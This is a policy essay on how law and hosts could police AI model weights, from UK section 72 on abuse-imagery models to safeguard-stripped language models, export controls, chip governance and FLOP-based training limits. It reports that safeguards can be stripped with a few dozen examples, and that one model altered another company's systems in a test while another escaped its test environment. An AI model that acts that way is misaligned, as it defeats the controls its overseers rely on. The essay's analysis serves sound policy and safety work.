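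A general image model that offenders can misuse should fall outside the offence, since nobody made it for that use. The government says in its factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse imagery. The text of the Act mostly supports this view, although "facilitating" is a broad word and a factsheet does not bind a court. The text also leaves a gap, because an offender who downloads an unaltered general model to misuse it does not seem to break section 72, though he breaks older laws as soon as he makes an image.

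Merged models are the most difficult case. A merged model combines the weights of two or more models in one new file, and hobbyists often build them from other people's merged models. Someone who knowingly merges an abuse adapter into a general model has plainly adapted it. But another hobbyist might then use that file to build a model for drawing landscapes, without knowing what it contains, and the new model may still be able to produce abuse images. A prosecutor could argue that part of it was made for that use, and the hobbyist could answer that he made the whole for landscapes. His lack of knowledge would be a defence to possessing or supplying the model but not to making it, so on a charge of making it he would depend on the court accepting that he had not made it "for use" in creating abuse images.

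Developers have also trained models on abuse images by accident. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,200 suspected abuse images among billions of links in a public dataset that developers had used to train image models. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. Section 72 would not prohibit a model trained this way, because its developer did not make it to generate abuse imagery. It is less clear whether the model's weights could count as an illegal image. British and American law both cover stored data that a computer can convert into an illegal image, and image models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly. But a model normally produces a picture only in response to a request, and a court might well decide that the weights are too unlike a stored photograph.

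A law could instead ban models based on their training data. In *No Loopholes* (2025), the IWF asked the European Union to prohibit training any AI model on existing abuse imagery, and to prohibit possessing such a model. This would avoid arguments about what the maker intended. But unless the offence required knowledge of the training data, it could criminalize everyone who had downloaded a popular model trained on the contaminated dataset.

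### Germany and the European Union

It may be easier to hold the developer of a general model criminally liable under German law than under section 72. In *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) considered a hypothetical case in which a user makes abuse images with a downloaded model, and varied one detail at a time. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars separately worked out who would be liable, then resolved their disagreements. Their conclusions are interpretations of the criminal code, and a court could disagree.

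They concluded that the user would be the main offender, but that the person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding him. Prosecutors would have to prove intent, not just carelessness. In German law, intent can include foreseeing that someone will probably use the model this way and accepting it. Good safeguards make such acceptance hard to prove, while missing or outdated ones are evidence of it. A clause in the terms of use forbidding abuse imagery would not protect the developer, and might help the prosecution by showing that he had foreseen the problem.

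Mojica-Hanke and colleagues would judge a downloadable model's safeguards at the moment of download, so a developer who leaves an old model online might have to keep them up to date. If someone else retrained the model, the main risk of liability would usually pass to the last person who changed it, because the original developer is further removed from the crime. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise developers to run models on their own servers where possible, so they can watch for misuse and stop it.

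A German charge of aiding also requires that a user commit, or at least attempt, the main crime. Section 72 would make a model's maker guilty before anyone had used the model.

The EU is rewriting its directive on child sexual abuse. In June 2025 the European Parliament voted for a version that would criminalise the use of AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for these crimes, wording close to Britain's. By September the main dispute over AI was whether people could keep generated images for personal use. The IWF objected that the police could hardly separate personal use from distribution when one person might hold hundreds of the images. The Council and the Parliament have since reached a provisional deal on the directive. A directive takes effect through national laws, so even after formal adoption the rules on models will depend on what each member state enacts.

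### The United States after Free Speech Coalition

Images that show no real child are harder to ban under American law. A 1996 federal law banned pictures that merely appeared to show a minor in sexual conduct, but the Supreme Court struck down that ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that *Ferber* had allowed bans because making the films abused children, whereas a computer-made picture "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government also argued that offenders might use such pictures to groom children, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove a picture was real. The majority thought neither problem justified banning lawful speech. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but wrote that the argument about proof might succeed if technology ever made the existing laws impossible to enforce, a possibility that image models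 have made much more plausible.

Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower definition of computer-made child pornography and an offence covering obscene pictures of children, real or not. Prosecutors in Wisconsin used the obscenity offence against Steven Anderegg, who was arrested in May 2024. They accused him of using an image model to make obscene pictures of children who did not exist, and of sending some to a fifteen-year-old boy. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed the charge of possessing the pictures, because *Stanley* protects people who keep obscene material at home and *Osborne* had made an exception only for pictures of real children. He let the other charges proceed, which were for producing the pictures, distributing them and sending them to the boy. The government appealed against the dismissal to the Seventh Circuit.

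If the judge's reasoning in *United States v. Anderegg* holds, an American may legally keep some of the pictures a model produces, and the government would need a separate reason to stop him keeping the model. Federal law does not seem to have an offence like the one in section 72. Congress would have a stronger legal basis for banning a model built to imitate a real child, since federal law already treats altered pictures of an identifiable minor as child pornography. Congress could also restrict supplying models more strictly than possessing them at home, as the judge did with the pictures.

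### What hosts have removed

There is little public evidence about the removal of these models, because most published figures count pictures. According to the government's press release, the IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-made abuse imagery between January and October 2025, up from 199 a year earlier. The number of AI images and videos it found fell from 6,459 to 5,560 over the same period. For the whole of 2025, according to the factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the IWF found 3,443 AI-made abuse videos, compared with about 13 in 2024. These figures do not show how many models are in circulation, because a single offender can make thousands of pictures with one model file.

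The same factsheet gives direct evidence that some of the models circulate. It describes an anonymous web page where the IWF found links to models imitating 128 named victims of child sexual abuse. Someone could use each model to make new pictures of a child whose original abuse images the police may have been trying to remove for years.

Related models have stayed available after one host banned them or their publisher withdrew them. In May 2025 a large site for sharing image models, under pressure from payment companies, banned models that imitate real people. Two months later the news outlet 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on another model-sharing site, where users had reuploaded them. Nearly all imitated adults, so the second host had no law like section 72 to consider. In August 2024 the company that had published one model trained on the contaminated dataset removed it from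 Hugging Face without explaining why, but copies uploaded by other people stayed online.

Hosts could share the hashes of the abuse models they remove, but there seems to be no such list on the scale of NCMEC's for images. Even a good list would miss merged and retrained versions, because weights have no established equivalent of a perceptual hash. The factsheet describes a scan that takes about 15 seconds to search a traveller's phone or laptop for files in the British police's database of abuse images. The scan recognises only files in that database, so it would presumably miss even a well-known model unless the police added the model's hash.

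Hosts also have trouble confirming that a suspected model generates abuse imagery. They can't tell by looking at the weights, and running the model could be a crime. Until a host has an authorised tester, it has to judge a file by its description, the uploader's other files and the places that link to it. With those clues, a host will identify a model openly sold for generating abuse imagery, but probably not one whose maker hasn't disclosed that purpose.

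### Language models without safeguards

Language models stripped of their safeguards are stored in the same kinds of file as models built to generate abuse imagery, and often on the same sites, but they have lawful uses and no agreed ban. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, reported that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Many were still there in November. The total is large, though it probably includes different sizes and formats of the same models.

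In early October Hugging Face removed a version of a Chinese open-weight model that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. The uploader's other models stayed up, including some described as unrestricted, as did other people's models that were also advertised for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed only that one.

The host's content policy forbids models designed to break into systems, disrupt them or write malicious code. Like section 72, this rule depends on what somebody made the file for. That test works fairly well for abuse imagery, since nobody has an innocent reason to train a model on it. But a model that no longer refuses requests could be meant for an attacker or for a security tester whose client has given permission. With little else to go on, a host may end up judging the advertisement, which the uploader can rewrite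 in a minute without changing the weights.

The danger is real but hard to measure. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which GLM-5.3, a recent Chinese open-weight model, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once the researchers removed its safeguards. Anthropic sells competing closed models, and known flaws are much easier to exploit than undiscovered ones, but a 12% success rate is still useful to a criminal who can keep trying.

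Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards on their own, but he objected to a large site offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse requests, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn". An expert would probably not say that about a model built to make child abuse images.

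### What the two kinds of model have in common

The format of a file does not seem to decide how strictly the law and hosts treat it. Parliament was willing to ban possession of models built to generate abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years, and no AI company seems to have campaigned against the ban. Yet thousands of language models stripped of their safeguards remain on a mainstream site, openly labelled as such. If weights were simply too hard to regulate, the law and hosts should have treated the two kinds of model more similarly.

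But abuse models and safeguard-stripped models differ in too many ways for anyone to tell how much of the contrast comes from lawful use and how much from moral agreement. Abuse models produce material that is already illegal, while much of what a safeguard-stripped model writes is harmless. The two also have different users, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models.

The evidence is also uneven. Stokel-Walker could count safeguard-stripped models because their uploaders labelled them. People who make abuse models have good reason not to label theirs, so a mainstream site that seems to have none may have removed them or may be hosting some undetected. The anonymous page of 128 victims suggests that the trade has at least partly moved elsewhere, as the trade in images did.

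A better test would be possible when section 72 takes effect. Researchers working with the IWF could count links to known abuse models before and after that date, and check how often removed models reappeared under a new hash. If links on cooperative sites fell but the same models came back in altered form, this would suggest that agreement gets hosts to act and that weights are still harder to recognise than pictures.

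## How strictly different kinds of weights could be policed

A government can police a model built to generate abuse imagery almost as strictly as it polices CSAM, but other weights need different rules. One class is general open-weight models, such as Qwen and GLM 5.2, which are in wide lawful use. A second is safeguard-stripped models, which are copies of general models that no longer refuse harmful requests. A third is models made for one prohibited purpose, including those that offenders train on abuse images. A fourth would be models that a government had tested and judged capable of causing a catastrophe, for example by guiding a small group through a biological attack. No government appears to have put a published model in that class yet.

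The table applies the five settings of enforcement intensity to each class. Entries marked (J) are judgements, and the rest follow existing practice or laws already passed.

| Setting | General open-weight models | Safeguard-stripped models | Models made for one prohibited purpose | Models judged capable of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the authorities watch | Nobody, until someone complains, because almost all holders are law-abiding | Uploads that advertise criminal uses (J), because their labels make them cheap to find | Model-sharing sites and known sellers (J), because retrained copies escape hash lists | Developers before release, large hosts and companies that rent out chips (J), because one missed copy may be enough |
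| Who is liable | People who commit crimes with a model, because merely holding one harms nobody | Suppliers who promote criminal use, and hosts that ignore notices (J), because security testers need the same files | Makers, suppliers, holders and hosts that knowingly keep the file, as in section 72, because it has almost no lawful use | Publishers, suppliers and hosts that fail to search, with a grace period for other holders (J), because many will have downloaded the file legally |
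| Severity of penalty | None for having the file, because having it is not an offence | Removal, then fines (J), because people disagree about whether supplying the file is wrong | Prison, up to five years under section 72, because the models can produce new abuse images of real children | Prison for supply, fines for simple possession (J), because long sentences deter little when arrest is unlikely |
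| Tolerated error | Very little (J), because removing a model disrupts many lawful users | Very little (J), because the file does not reveal the holder's purpose | Hosts hide suspect files first and check later (J), because a mistake costs little | Officials may delay a release on weak evidence but need strong evidence to search a home (J), because a search does more harm |
| Reach abroad | Ordinary police cooperation against crimes, because other governments build on these models | Requests to large foreign hosts (J), because anyone can make another copy | Joint operations like those against CSAM sites (J), because most governments already ban the images | Agreements with every country that trains or hosts such models (J), because one country can supply the rest |

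If tests showed that a general model could cause a catastrophe, every copy would move to the class in the last column, including copies that still refused harmful requests. Gomes cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards in minutes. A host that deletes a copy without safeguards but keeps the original therefore stops only people who lack the skill or patience to remove the safeguards themselves. Stopping those people may be a good reason to delete files advertised for attacks, but it does not justify chasing every copy abroad.

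Gomes also identifies a gap in European rules. People who alter a general-purpose model take on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing safeguards takes too little computing power to meet that threshold. A rule based on what a change does to the model would cover copies without safeguards better than one based on how much computing the change took.

### Penalties for keeping a copy

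Research on deterrence gives a reason for the proposed fines for possessing a catastrophic model, though they may look too light beside the prison terms for possessing CSAM. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed decades of studies in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the chance of arrest than to the length of the sentence. He also found little evidence that lengthening already long sentences prevents enough crime to justify the cost.

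Later studies mostly support this. David Lee and Justin McCrary (2017) examined arrests in Florida, where courts punish people far more severely once they turn 18, and found that offending fell by only about 2% at that age. Severity can matter more when the increase is extreme. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2007) estimated that California's three-strikes law, under which people with two serious convictions faced 25 years to life for a third, cut felony arrests in that group by 17–20%.

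Making punishment more certain does not always work either. A probation programme in Hawaii that jailed people for a few days after each violation had impressive early results. But in a trial in four other states, published in 2016, the approach did no better than ordinary probation at preventing new arrests.

A Swedish copyright law is a closer comparison to a ban on files. From April 2009, it made it easier for copyright holders to identify people who shared music and films illegally. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang (2014) estimated that internet traffic fell by 16% in the first six months, but the effect then almost disappeared, probably because the law led to so few cases that downloaders stopped fearing detection.

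If police caught one in 10,000 private holders of a prohibited model each year, a ten-year sentence would amount to an average of about nine hours in prison per holder, and doubling the sentence would add another nine. If police caught one holder in 100 and courts imposed a month in prison, the average would be about seven hours, but the research suggests that this would deter more people. However, catching that many private holders would require police to inspect personal computers on a scale that few democracies would accept.

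Hosts can detect uploads much more easily. If a large site checked each new model and promptly closed the accounts of people who reposted a prohibited one, those people would be nearly certain to face some consequence, even if a mild one. A possession offence with a modest penalty would still be useful, because police could seize the file from someone they already suspected of planning an attack. An amnesty would encourage people to delete old copies, whereas the threat of a long sentence might discourage an engineer from reporting a copy found on a company server.

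Most of this research is about ordinary crime and may not apply to someone willing to kill thousands. The authorities would have to stop that person from getting the model or the materials for an attack.

### The conflict over catastrophic models

Model weights justify stricter enforcement than CSAM receives when one missed copy may be enough for an attack, at least if many of the people who hold copies are dangerous.

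But a government enforcing such a ban would have less help than it has against CSAM. Hosts and jurors might doubt that the model was dangerous, and vaccine researchers and intelligence agencies might want to keep it.

Resistance to a ban would probably grow with the danger of the model, because the abilities that justify a stricter ban also give lawful users and governments more reason to oppose it or seek an exemption. A model that can design a pathogen is likely to be unusually good at other biology, and one that can break into a power grid can help engineers find the grid's weaknesses. CSAM bans face no similar conflict, because worse abuse does not make an image more useful to anyone with a lawful purpose.

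Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* predicts that governments will overcome this resistance. It argues that intelligence agencies will not allow wide access to models with advanced hacking or biological abilities, and that the same pressures will force China to retreat from open weights. China's draft export rules offer some support for the second claim. Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* says that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models but "is making clear that it can". Restricting public access is still easier than persuading a government to give up its own copy.

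### Driving dangerous models underground

MacCarthy would ban models that fail a safety review and accept that some copies would survive in criminal markets. Such a ban could work well if the review takes place before the weights are published. He notes that Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the successor to the closed model that altered another company's systems during a test. A reviewer with power over Meta could examine the new model and require changes while the company still holds every copy. MacCarthy also reports that Kimi K3 escaped its test environment, according to cybersecurity researchers, though it did not intrude on anyone else's systems. Because others already have copies of K3, a reviewer could now only ask people to stop using it.

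Once a model's weights have been published, a ban would mainly deter law-abiding users. MacCarthy compares the trade in banned models to dark-web markets, which ordinary companies avoid but criminals already use.

Gomes adds that people who move to hidden channels become harder to supervise. A company using a model through an American cloud provider leaves records, and the provider can cut off its access. If the company moves the model to a private server or a foreign host, the authorities lose both advantages. This is a strong objection to banning general models, because many of their users would rather stay within the law. It is weaker for a model judged capable of causing a catastrophe, because a would-be attacker has reason to avoid a monitored service even when the model is legal.

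A ban would also need rules for copies that other people run or modify. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company running one on its own servers, or to an American start-up's improved version that someone later hosts in Europe. It cites a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. MacCarthy's narrower ban would not cover most of those models, but it would need the same rules for the few it did cover.

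### Export law and its chokepoints

Export law lets a government act at the points where models, chips or computing services cross a border or reach a foreign user. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". The June order that led Anthropic to cut off all its customers shows how effective these controls can be while a developer still holds the weights.

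Published weights are harder to restrict through export law. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule on closed models exempted open weights because the department judged that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks". It could decide differently about a more dangerous model, but it would have to require a licence before the weights were published. Export law also does little to stop Americans from downloading a model for use in the United States.

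A government could still restrict the rented machines that run the largest models, or it could target hosts. Lawfare reported in summer 2026 that the administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If such an order covered all of a country's models rather than only those that had failed a test, it would probably make hosts more willing to remove files, including harmless ones.

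Just Security accepts that export controls may gain time, but doubts that they can determine which country leads once developers around the world share and adapt open weights. Even if controls fail to preserve an American lead, they could still reduce the harm from a dangerous release if defenders use the extra time.

The Anthropic order came in an unpublished letter and never appeared in the Federal Register, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. Procedures such as published criteria and a prompt appeal would also make it easier for other governments to tell a safety decision from a trade dispute.

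### Controlling chips instead of files

In his paper on the "open-weight paradox", Gomes proposes leaving weights widely available and governing the hardware that runs them. He argues that a government can trace chips but cannot stop people from copying files, as the United States learned when it tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s. One design he favours, called FlexHEG, puts an AI chip and a second processor together in a tamper-proof case. The second processor checks that the chip follows set rules and can prove this to an inspector without revealing the owner's data.

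Gomes suggests starting with three rules. Chips would keep a signed record of any training that used more than a set amount of computing power. The most capable models would run only as registered copies, to prevent unauthorised duplication. Chips would also have to check in periodically or lose some of their abilities. Owners could renew a licence offline, which would let hospitals or military bases use the chips without a permanent internet connection.

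The second rule is the most useful against a catastrophic model, but letting a model run only as a registered copy conflicts with the freedom that defines open weights, which is that people can download a model and use it on any machine. The rule could work for a new model that needed special chips, but not for a copy of K3 running on hardware that someone already owned. The other two rules would produce better records, but an inspector could not tell from a record of a training run whether someone was using the finished model to plan an attack.

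Old chips are another problem. Gomes compares the transition to the end of leaded petrol, when governments set stricter standards for new production and let the old supply run down. That model suits additive harm, since less lead in the air means less poisoning, but one group with old hardware can cause threshold harm. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make this point in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, arguing that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not on their share of the world's supply.

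The technology was also far from ready in 2025. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gave chips that enforce rules, chips that report their location and models that run only on particular hardware its lowest rating, which is for ideas without a working prototype. It gave its highest rating to limits on publishing models, which require no new technology. Secure processors already exist, but Gomes says most are ordinary computer processors. In one test of DeepSeek models, graphics chips ran about twelve times as fast on average as ordinary processors.

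Controlling chips would still involve intrusive monitoring. Gomes acknowledges that a government could use such controls to watch legitimate researchers or shut down its opponents' computers, and that even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that another country could shut off. He would require approval from several parties for any shutdown, a public record of each decision, and rules that expire unless legislators renew them. These safeguards would reduce the risk of abuse but could slow the response to an emergency.

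### Stopping the training of catastrophic models

The most ambitious response is to stop anyone from training a model that could cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They want the United States and China to lead an agreement against building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task. Their main concern is losing control of such a system, but the same agreement could prevent the training of a model that helped terrorists.

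The limits use a measure called FLOP, short for floating-point operations. One operation is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for decimals. FLOP measures the total work done in training, while FLOP/s measures how fast a chip can do it. A common rule of thumb gives the total for a language model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters used per token × number of training tokens

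Scher and colleagues would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (1 followed by 24 zeros). Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, just within the limit. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on the same amount of text, which is only a guess, the run used about nine times as much compute as the limit allows.

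Under the proposal, developers would need approval and monitoring for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not for smaller ones. Anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, so the proposal would be less disruptive than a ban on weights. A hospital, for example, could keep its current software while developers stopped building more powerful successors.

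Training a model is also easier to monitor than its later use, partly because a few companies make nearly all the chips. Barnett supports inspections by citing the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. But nuclear missiles are easier to count than training runs, and Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign such an agreement now.

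### When hidden chips become too hard to find

A limit on training works only if inspectors can find the chips that might be used to break it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the level of computing at which a policy stops being effective. They divide enforcement into stopping misuse of chips in monitored facilities, keeping new chips out of unmonitored hands, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations require less computing.

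The table combines their evidence with a simple calculation. It gives each site's computing power as an equivalent number of H100s, each assumed to do 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about half its rated speed.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Visible signs if nobody hides them |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Large cooling equipment and a 10-megawatt power demand |
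| 1,000 | 23 days | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 7.6 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that detection starts to fail below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They rely on a satellite study in which software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. This is thin evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better. But a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the 10²⁴ limit in a little over three weeks. Owners who deliberately hid their chips might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 of them.

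Sales records could help where satellites fail. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but about a million might remain untraced. Smuggling adds to the problem. Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 each, that would be roughly 5,000 chips, enough to reach the limit in under five days.

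The search would also get harder each year as training methods improved. At the slowest rate of improvement Barnett cites, training a model with an ability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today would require only 10²² in a little over four years, and sixteen unmonitored H100s could then do it in about two weeks. At the fastest rate, the same reduction would take just over a year.

Scher and colleagues would ban some research on general AI to slow this progress, and would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. Still, a government would have to watch people who had committed no crime and might never build a dangerous model. CSAM policing has no real counterpart, since nobody restricts research on better cameras.

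Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse these powers, but reply that superintelligence could give far more power to the few people who controlled it. That argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely without an agreement. Someone worried mainly about one model's knowledge of viruses could reasonably prefer a pre-release test and better biological defences to decades of research controls.

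A training ban also doesn't cover weights that developers have already published. Scher and colleagues leave existing models in use because they do not consider them catastrophic, but later tests or better ways of using the models could prove that judgment wrong. Even K3 runs on far fewer chips than satellites can detect. Barnett and colleagues hope to exempt consumer computers from monitoring, but warn that this may be impossible if sufficiently advanced models have spread.

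Recalling the files would not solve this problem, because nobody can yet verify that every copy is gone, even if the developer never published the weights. Barnett says tamper-proof records might account for every authorised copy made during training, but someone could still extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the chips. The developer could do this more easily than an outsider, so a rival government could not rely on the developer's promise. Among the ways governments could lose control, Barnett classes a refusal to allow inspections as reversible, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.
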